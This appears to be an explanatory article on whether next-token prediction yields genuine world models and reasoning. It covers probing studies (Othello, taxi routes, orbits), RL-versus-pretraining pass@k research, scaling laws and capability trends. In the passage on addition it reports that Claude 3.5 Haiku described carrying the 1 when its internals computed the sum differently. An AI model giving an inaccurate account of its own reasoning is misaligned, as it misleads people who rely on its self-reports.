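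A model can predict accurately without having learned the underlying laws. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will still make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because a column is hardly ever full.

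### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The model saw each game only as a list of the squares played, without the board, the rules or any indication of which squares were next to each other. In new games, its top choice of move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorization can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of only 0.02 percent on those games.

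Li and colleagues tested whether the model kept track of the board by training a probe, a small separate network that predicts what is on each square from the model's internal numbers. The best probe got 1.7 percent of squares wrong. Because a probe might compute the board itself from leftover information about the moves, they also tried probes on an untrained copy of the model. Those got at least 25 percent of squares wrong.

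A model could hold this information without using it, so Li and colleagues altered the model's internal numbers until the probe read one square differently, then let the model continue. Its predictions changed to fit the altered board. It made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. If it had ignored the change, it would have made an average of 2.68. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, which the model can't have seen in training.

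Li and colleagues could read the board well only with a fairly complex probe. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a much simpler probe works if it labels each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy.

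These results refute the claim that next-token training can teach a model only which tokens tend to follow which. But Othello is an easy case, since the list of moves determines the board and every game follows the same few rules.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether such models also use the board when they learn something new. They gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained an Othello model on 100 examples. A model that relied on the board should give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the transformer scored 0.70, but an untrained one scored 0.71. The model tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. The next-token objective doesn't directly reward telling such boards apart until later moves depend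 on the difference.

The same paper also reports a more favourable result. When Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that had never learned to predict moves. It had therefore learned a good deal about the board from predicting moves, even though it didn't consistently build on that knowledge.

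### Good routes and a bad map

Vafa and colleagues based the main experiment of their 2024 paper on taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, north-east, east", and transformers learned to predict the next direction. The models almost always chose a turn that was possible at the current intersection, and they usually found the shortest route.

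A model with the right map should treat two journeys the same way once they reach the same corner, because the same streets lead on from there, but these models often didn't. The map that Vafa and colleagues drew to fit the models' routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets.

They also tested detours, by repeatedly forcing a model to take a legal turn that it considered unlikely. The results depended heavily on the training routes, as figures from Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, show:

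| Training routes | Intersections that researchers could reliably identify from the model's internal numbers | Journeys completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Roughly shortest routes | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random wandering | 99.6% | 63.1% |

Beckmann and colleagues examined the model trained on random wandering and found that it had an accurate map after all. When they changed its internal record of its position to an intersection next to the destination, it usually chose the correct turn from there. Its mistakes came mostly from losing track of where it was. The model represents thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and on unusually long journeys the pattern for the right intersection can become too weak. Another intersection's pattern then takes over, and the model makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. When the researchers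 kept strengthening the right pattern, the model completed 71.9 percent of journeys with detours instead of 63.1 percent, so losing its position explains only some of the failures.

Their reply shows that a model can have a good map and still produce routes that suggest a bad one. It doesn't apply to the models trained on the shortest or roughly shortest routes, which had poor maps and almost never handled detours. All three models learned by next-token prediction, and the last two in the table were the same size, so the difference between those two came from the routes they were trained on. Routes that are close to the shortest contain little information about what to do after a wrong turn.

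Changing the training objective has helped less. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict its next internal state as well as the next direction. When Beckmann and colleagues tried this on random routes, the share of streets they could recover from the model rose from 81.9 to 94.8 percent, but success with detours rose only from 77.5 to 78.5 percent. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a model handled detours better when trained to predict several directions at once, with an additional objective for its internal states.

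### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn the law behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. The model predicted new orbits almost perfectly.

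They then trained it further to calculate the force between a planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they gave the model the true force at 1 percent of the points, and it predicted the rest badly. In a larger test, they used software to find the formula that best fitted the model's answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't even include the distance. When they repeated the test with a simple program that received the masses, positions and velocities directly, they recovered Newton's law every time.

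So the model could predict orbits very accurately without being able to apply Newton's law, but it may have learned Kepler's laws. The simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so each orbit was an ellipse, and continuing the ellipse predicts the next position as well as calculating the force does. Because both methods give the same loss, training can't favour Newton's law over Kepler's.

The tokens also made the force hard to detect. Each token covered about 2 million kilometres. If Earth repeated the previous week's movement in a straight line, it would end up about one token away from its true position, and the Sun's gravity accounts for that difference. For Jupiter, the difference is about a twenty-seventh of a token, so it is lost in rounding, and a model would need many weeks of positions to detect it.

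Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a different result by changing the design. They used exact coordinates instead of tokens and added small random errors to the positions during training, so that the model learned to cope with its own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions the model could see. Two are enough to apply Newton's law, because over a short time

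next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. With two past positions, a probe could recover the force almost perfectly from the model's internal numbers, with a fit of 0.999 on a scale where 1 is exact. The fit for the dimensions of the ellipse was only about 0.9. With 100 positions the pattern was reversed, at 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force.

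The version with 100 positions also made better predictions, since an error in one position matters less when the model fits a curve through many. In this experiment, the model with the lower prediction error had learned less of Newton's law. This is evidence that a lower loss does not always mean a deeper explanation. The result might well be different if the planets pulled strongly on one another, because fitting ellipses would then give bad predictions.

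Liu and colleagues relied on knowing in advance that two positions were enough to predict the next one and that they should look for a force. They gave all their simulated suns the same mass, so a planet's acceleration depended only on its position, whereas Vafa and colleagues had varied the masses. A model that outputs exact coordinates is also no longer selecting the next token from a fixed list.

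### How language models add

Addition is a simpler test of whether a model has learned a law or a set of local rules. In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues studied addition in ordinary language models and described the method they found as a "bag of heuristics". Individual units in the network respond to simple patterns in the numbers and raise the probability of every answer that fits. Given 27 + 56, for example, one unit might raise the probability of answers between 80 and 89, and another might do the same for answers that end in 3. Only 83 fits both, so the model gets the right answer although no single unit computes the sum.

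In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed that language models add by using trigonometry. In their account, a model represents a number as positions on several dials, together with a measure of its overall size. On a dial with ten marks, 27 points to 7 and 56 points to 6. Turning the dial 7 marks and then 6 more takes it past the top to 3, the last digit of 83. A dial with 100 marks would give the whole answer, but its marks are only 3.6 degrees apart and easy to confuse, while those on the ten-mark dial are 36 degrees apart. Combining the dials gives a more reliable answer. The network can add two angles by multiplying their sines and cosines:

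cos(2π(a + b)/T) = cos(2πa/T) · cos(2πb/T) − sin(2πa/T) · sin(2πb/T)

Here a and b are the numbers and T is the number of marks on the dial.

The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A unit that responds whenever the answer ends in 3 could be a detector for one mark on the ten-mark dial. The accounts differ on whether the units share an underlying structure. If they do, the model can add pairs of numbers it has never seen, while separate rules work only for the patterns they cover. Anthropic's researchers found a similar division of labour when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer, and another worked out that it ends in 5. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

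These findings are about short sums that a model does in one pass, so they don't show that it lacks a general method when it can write out each column and carry.

### What small models can tell us about large ones

The Othello, taxi and orbit models were much smaller than current language models, and each learned a single task. They can still be counterexamples to general claims, but they can't show how often a large language model learns the underlying laws.

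Large models also have very different training data. Physics books state Newton's law and apply it to falling apples, tides and rockets, so training on them encourages a model to learn the law in a way that training only on orbits doesn't. Failure to discover the law is therefore less likely to matter, but a model can learn a law and still fail to identify where it applies.

Vafa and colleagues tested this on a small scale with OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the true force at 10 of those positions, and asked for the values at the rest. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting a sun but not that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor.

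The pattern isn't hard to find for someone who thinks of gravity. In the paper's example prompt, multiplying the value by the squared distance gives about 0.0212 at both points shown with known values. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at the last point gives the missing value, about 0.000032. All three models had surely read Newton's law many times in training, so their difficulty was recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems and three models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

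### Models that have never read modern physics

A model that has read about relativity can repeat the theory, so its answers don't show whether it could have discovered relativity itself. A model trained only on older text would be a fairer test. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one such model, for classical Chinese, and lists several others, including GPT-1900 and Talkie-1930, each named after the last year of its training text. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1900 is no substitute. The paper cites researchers who argue that neither instructions nor further training on old text removes later ideas from a model.

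Published tests have mostly measured what these models know about history and whether later knowledge has leaked into their training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested its models on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The models became worse at predicting the descriptions from around the final year of their training text onwards, as they should, but the paper warns that this doesn't rule out leaks. An old book reprinted with a modern introduction could contain the answer to a physics question.

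One test of later physics could be to ask a model trained on text up to 1913 how far the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight. The model could have read Einstein's 1911 answer of 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). His finished theory of 1915 gave about twice as much, and astronomers' measurements in 1919 supported it. If the model reached the 1915 figure with a valid argument, that would be strong evidence against Zahavy's view that language models can't make the kind of leap Einstein made.

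The researchers would have to avoid giving hints, because asking whether gravity curves space would supply the main idea. They would also have to limit the number of attempts, because if a model produced 1,000 theories and a modern physicist picked out the right one, much of the success would be due to the physicist.

A failure would be much less informative, because current models are weak. According to *A Language Model from 1913*, GPT-1900 got 23.9 percent on a set of difficult school science questions, about the same as guessing among four answers, and Talkie-1930 got 35.6 percent. Some of those questions may depend on later science, but these models also do badly on questions about the past. In *Chronologic* (2026), a version of Talkie-1930 trained to follow instructions scored 22.6 on knowledge of the past, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. A much larger model would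 be a better test, but the amount of surviving text from before 1913 limits how well anyone could train one.

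## How much of the progress is due to prediction, and how far it scales

The strongest results of 2026 in mathematics and programming came from systems that combined next-token prediction with reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and often tools. Someone who said in 2022 that a text predictor would never get this far can reply that none of these systems is only a text predictor.

Sceptics say that prediction alone stalled and developers had to add something else. A good example for them is GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at its release in February 2025. OpenAI hadn't used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason at length. It scored 36.7 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, while o3-mini, a much cheaper model that had this training, scored 87.3 percent. But the older GPT-4o, which also lacked the training, had scored 9.3 percent.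 Models without the extra training were still improving, though reinforcement learning had improved others more.

The usual reply is that reinforcement learning draws out what prediction had already taught. One reason to believe this is that a reward contains so little information. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2025 that reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information to learn from per hour of training. Learning algebra from nothing this way would be very slow. A model without pretraining would also almost never write a correct solution by chance, so it would almost never be rewarded.

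*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes commenters who say that later training only adds layers on top of a machine that still runs on prediction. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that prediction stalled, because if later training adds little, most of the system's abilities come from prediction. If those abilities come mainly from later training instead, calling the system a mere predictor leaves out their main source.

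### One attempt and many

Researchers test these readings by giving base models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Chen and colleagues used this measure to evaluate Codex.

Suppose a test has ten problems. A base model has a 5 percent chance per attempt of solving each of eight problems, and no chance of solving the other two. After reinforcement learning, it has an 80 percent chance with five of those eight and no chance with the rest. Its pass@1 has risen from 4 to 40 percent. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve about 80 percent of the problems and the trained model only 50 percent, because training made it more reliable on five problems but unable to solve three that it could occasionally solve before.

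Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on 821 others:

| Steps of reinforcement learning | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
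|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The drop at 256 attempts is small, and a few of the training methods Yue and colleagues compared produced a slight gain instead. More importantly, extensive training enabled the models to solve few new problems. In another comparison, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a reinforcement-trained model solved 19 given many attempts, while its base model solved 23, including all of those 19. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

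Other researchers have found much the same. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a base model solved, within 64 attempts, all 29 of the school-level problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from. When answers had to be short, 82 percent of the change in score came from whether the models finished in time. With enough room to finish, the trained models were right more often, but at most 2.1 percentage points of the gain came from problems that their starting models had failed in all eight attempts. Those starting models had already learned to write long chains of thought, so Yang's comparison shows what further reinforcement learning adds, not what it adds to pure prediction.

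Yue and colleagues found that one method, distillation, did enable a model to solve new problems. In distillation, developers train a model on solutions written by a stronger one, in this case DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation normally uses the next-token objective, so here training on prediction gave a model new ways to reason, though this required a stronger model that had learned them partly through reinforcement learning.

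### Better answers without more training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes good answers more likely, choosing more carefully among a base model's answers should give some of the same benefit. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got such a benefit this way without training, an answer key or a checking program.

Karan and Du took the probability of each complete answer, raised it to the fourth power, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. This favours answers to which the model already assigns a high probability. The low temperature in the chess experiment instead sharpens one choice at a time. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first beginning leads to a single answer with a probability of 40 percent, and the second leads to either of two answers with 30 percent each. With low temperature at the same strength, the model would choose the second beginning 84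 percent of the time, because its two answers add up to 60 percent. With Karan and Du's method, it would choose the first beginning 61 percent of the time, because that leads to the most likely complete answer.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so the program approximates the result. It writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it, and rewrites everything after that point. It compares the probabilities of the two versions to decide which to keep. After ten rewrites, it extends the answer and repeats the process.

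On 500 problems from the MATH collection, this sampling method raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6 to 74.8 percent, compared with 78.5 percent after reinforcement learning. On the HumanEval programming problems it scored 57.3 percent, compared with 53.7 percent for the reinforcement-trained model, though that model's reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. The method used nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation. Sampling at low temperature alone reached 69 percent on the MATH problems, so most of the improvement did not require the more elaborate method.

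The method works less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from it on AIME problems, even though reinforcement learning raised a small model's score on them from 10.0 to 19.3 percent.

They then ran the base model and the reinforcement-trained model side by side. Wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the program used the trained model's choice, and the base model wrote everything else. The trained model supplied only about 4 percent of the tokens, but the score rose to 18.4 percent, an increase equal to 90.5 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning. Making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, produced about a third of the gain.

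This is good evidence that the base model could already carry out most of the steps. But reinforcement learning may have contributed more than 4 percent of the ability, because each borrowed token changed what the base model wrote next, and the answers became nearly twice as long. When the program used the base model's own most likely token at the same points, most of the benefit from the later choices disappeared, so the trained model had learned something about which token to choose.

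### When reinforcement learning adds something new

A high pass@k doesn't always mean a model can solve a problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64 percent chance of getting a given answer right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models catch up with reinforcement-trained ones partly through lucky guesses. When they counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, a reinforcement-trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

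Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning. They checked its reliability by hand, but it could still have missed errors. Yue and colleagues had also looked for lucky guesses, and found correct reasoning in at least one answer to 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems that their base model solved. Their programming results are even harder to explain by luck, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests. Guessing probably explains some of the base models' success on contest problems, but not the whole pattern.

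A more controlled experiment suggests that both sides are right about different problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue of the earlier paper) trained small models from scratch on invented word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length made the models more reliable at them, but given 128 attempts at each problem, they solved no more than before. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, helped the models solve more problems of that length and more with 15 to 20, which the base model almost never solved.

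Pretraining still had to supply the starting point. Reinforcement learning couldn't teach a model to handle problems set in a certain kind of story if they made up none or only 0.1 percent of the pretraining text, but 1 percent was enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result for problems that chain several calculations. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts if the model had seen examples with two parts, but it didn't help a model that had seen only single calculations. In *OMEGA* (2025), too, models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both.

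Results from other tasks are more favourable to reinforcement learning. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained on it learned to handle more numbers than they had practised with, and to build expressions with unfamiliar structures. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach behaviours that a base model almost never shows, as long as the rewards are accurate and frequent enough to guide it. So the base model's abilities aren't a fixed limit, but a reward that comes only at the end of a correct answer is a poor way to get far beyond them.

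When a model fails every attempt at a problem, developers can also train it on a few worked examples. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. They trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these problems, then used reinforcement learning, and did this three times. On average, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

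Whether a base model "already had" an ability depends partly on how many attempts we allow. Suppose a proof takes 30 decisions. A base model that makes each one correctly half the time would complete the proof about once in a billion attempts. If reinforcement learning on shorter proofs raises its success at each decision to 95 percent, it will complete the long proof 21 percent of the time. The base model was capable of every step, but nobody could have got the proof out of it by trying again. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, in which even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. Their results at 256 or 1,024 attempts are informative because people can make that many.

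Base models are also changing. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes testing a base model with many attempts after a "reasoning stage" in its training, and reports that other recent base models sometimes solve difficult tasks without examples. The text used at such stages often includes solutions written by reinforcement-trained models. If a base model learns to reason from these solutions, it is learning through prediction what other models learned through reinforcement. Comparing a 2026 base model with its finished version may therefore overstate how much of the progress is due to prediction.

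Most of these experiments used models with no more than 32 billion parameters and far less reinforcement learning than the leading companies can run. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would give a model abilities that its base model lacks. Nobody outside those companies can run the same comparison on a system like the one that produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

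### What a tenfold increase buys

Prediction also has a record of its own to extrapolate from. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses. Researchers know it by the name of the largest model in the study, Chinchilla:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited training text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

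Because a is 0.34, a model with ten times as many parameters has its second term divided by 10^0.34, or about 2.2. The training computation grows roughly in proportion to N times D. For Chinchilla itself, the formula gives:

| Model | Training computation | Loss, in nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1 | 1.94 |
| Ten times the parameters | 10 | 1.89 |
| Ten times the text | 10 | 1.86 |
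| Ten times both | 100 | 1.81 |
| No limit on either | Unlimited | 1.69 |

Making the model ten times larger lowers its loss by only 0.045 nats, or a little over 2 percent. A hundred times as much computation, used for both a larger model and more text, removes about half of the avoidable loss. The exact numbers are uncertain. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024, they put E, the unavoidable loss, at about 1.82.

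E is the lowest average loss a model can reach, but it doesn't limit how well a model can reason. If a problem determines its answer and the text always gives the right one, the answer adds nothing to E, so a model whose loss reached E would get it right every time. Because answers to hard problems make up little of the text, a model can get much better at them while its average loss hardly changes.

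We therefore can't use the formula to predict where reasoning will stop improving, but it does show why scaling becomes expensive. Each tenfold increase in size costs ten times as much as the one before and reduces the loss by less. Using an older formula from OpenAI, Ord calculated that halving the loss would take about a million times as much computation.

### One internet

Developers may run short of training text before they run short of money. At a conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, who had argued the year before that prediction could surpass human performance, said that pretraining as researchers knew it would end. He argued that computers keep getting faster, but the supply of data, which he compared to a fossil fuel, isn't growing because there is only one internet.

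Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. Xiaomi's larger model trained on 30 trillion, so one more tenfold increase would use up the supply. By the Chinchilla formula, that increase would lower the loss by about 0.03 nats. A large enough model trained on all 300 trillion tokens would then be only about 0.04 nats above the floor.

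Running out of text could still matter, because the missing 0.04 nats could include rare and difficult knowledge. Developers can train on the same text several times or on text written by other models. The first few repetitions help almost as much as new text. Neither method adds new facts about the world, but model-written solutions to mathematics problems can be useful if a program has checked them.

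By late 2025, Sutskever had become more doubtful about scale itself. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that 2020 to 2025 was the age of scaling and that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thought models generalise much worse than people, and that a hundredfold increase in scale would improve them but not transform them. This is consistent with his earlier argument, since larger models trained on a limited supply of text could still be far from predicting it perfectly.

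### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, disagrees more deeply with the method. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models depend heavily on human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Many people had taken the success of language models as proof that he was right in his essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods that use more computation usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge.

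In his view, intelligence means achieving goals, and predicting the next token isn't a goal because it doesn't change anything in the world. A predictor learns what a person would say in a situation, not what would happen if it acted. It also can't detect during ordinary use that it was wrong. If a user follows its advice and the plan fails, the model's parameters stay the same, and it may give the next user the same advice.

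Reinforcement learning addresses part of this, because it gives a model a goal and lets it learn from the results of its own actions. Patel suggested that prediction could supply the starting knowledge for this kind of learning, much as school prepares someone for a job. Sutton doubted it, and he considered success in mathematics weak evidence because working out the consequences of assumptions differs from learning how the physical world behaves.

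His point about learning during use is the hardest to answer. Current systems can keep notes and read them later, but they usually don't update their parameters as they work. A new employee gets better at a job over several months, whereas a model has to rely on its notes until the developer trains the next version. This limit comes from how companies deploy models, not from the next-token objective. A developer could keep training a model on its own results, provided the training didn't damage what the model already knows.

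Learning from experience also doesn't guarantee learning quickly. Waymo's driving system learns from experience, and Transformer reports that it has driven more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation. The article's author needed 50 hours of supervised practice to qualify for a driving test in Florida. At 30 miles an hour that is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven more than 100,000 times as far. Switching from prediction to experience hasn't yet reproduced whatever lets people learn from so little.

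### The trend so far

Progress had not slowed by late 2026 on the broadest measures. The research organisation METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives estimates of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. By May 2026 METR was reporting at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. Most of the tasks involve software, so the trend doesn't describe progress in robotics or scientific judgment.

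Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The best score on it rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5, then to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it had before.

The faster period largely coincides with the spread of reinforcement learning for reasoning, which is some evidence that prediction alone would have produced slower progress. But the faster period began in April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1, and companies were also improving their training text, building larger models and giving them better tools, so the trend reflects all of these changes together. Measuring how much of it comes from prediction would require testing base models from each year, trained without text written by reinforcement-trained models, on the same problems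 with the same number of attempts.

Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 because of the computation that mixture requires. When reinforcement learning used 1 percent as much computation as pretraining, a developer could increase it tenfold and add only 9 percent to total computation. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord estimated in 2025, from OpenAI's published results, that matching the improvement from one generation of GPT to the next would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. His estimate assumes that the methods stay as inefficient as they were, but researchers have a strong incentive to improve them. If he is right, METR's doubling time, which later estimates put at about four months, should start to lengthen in 2027.
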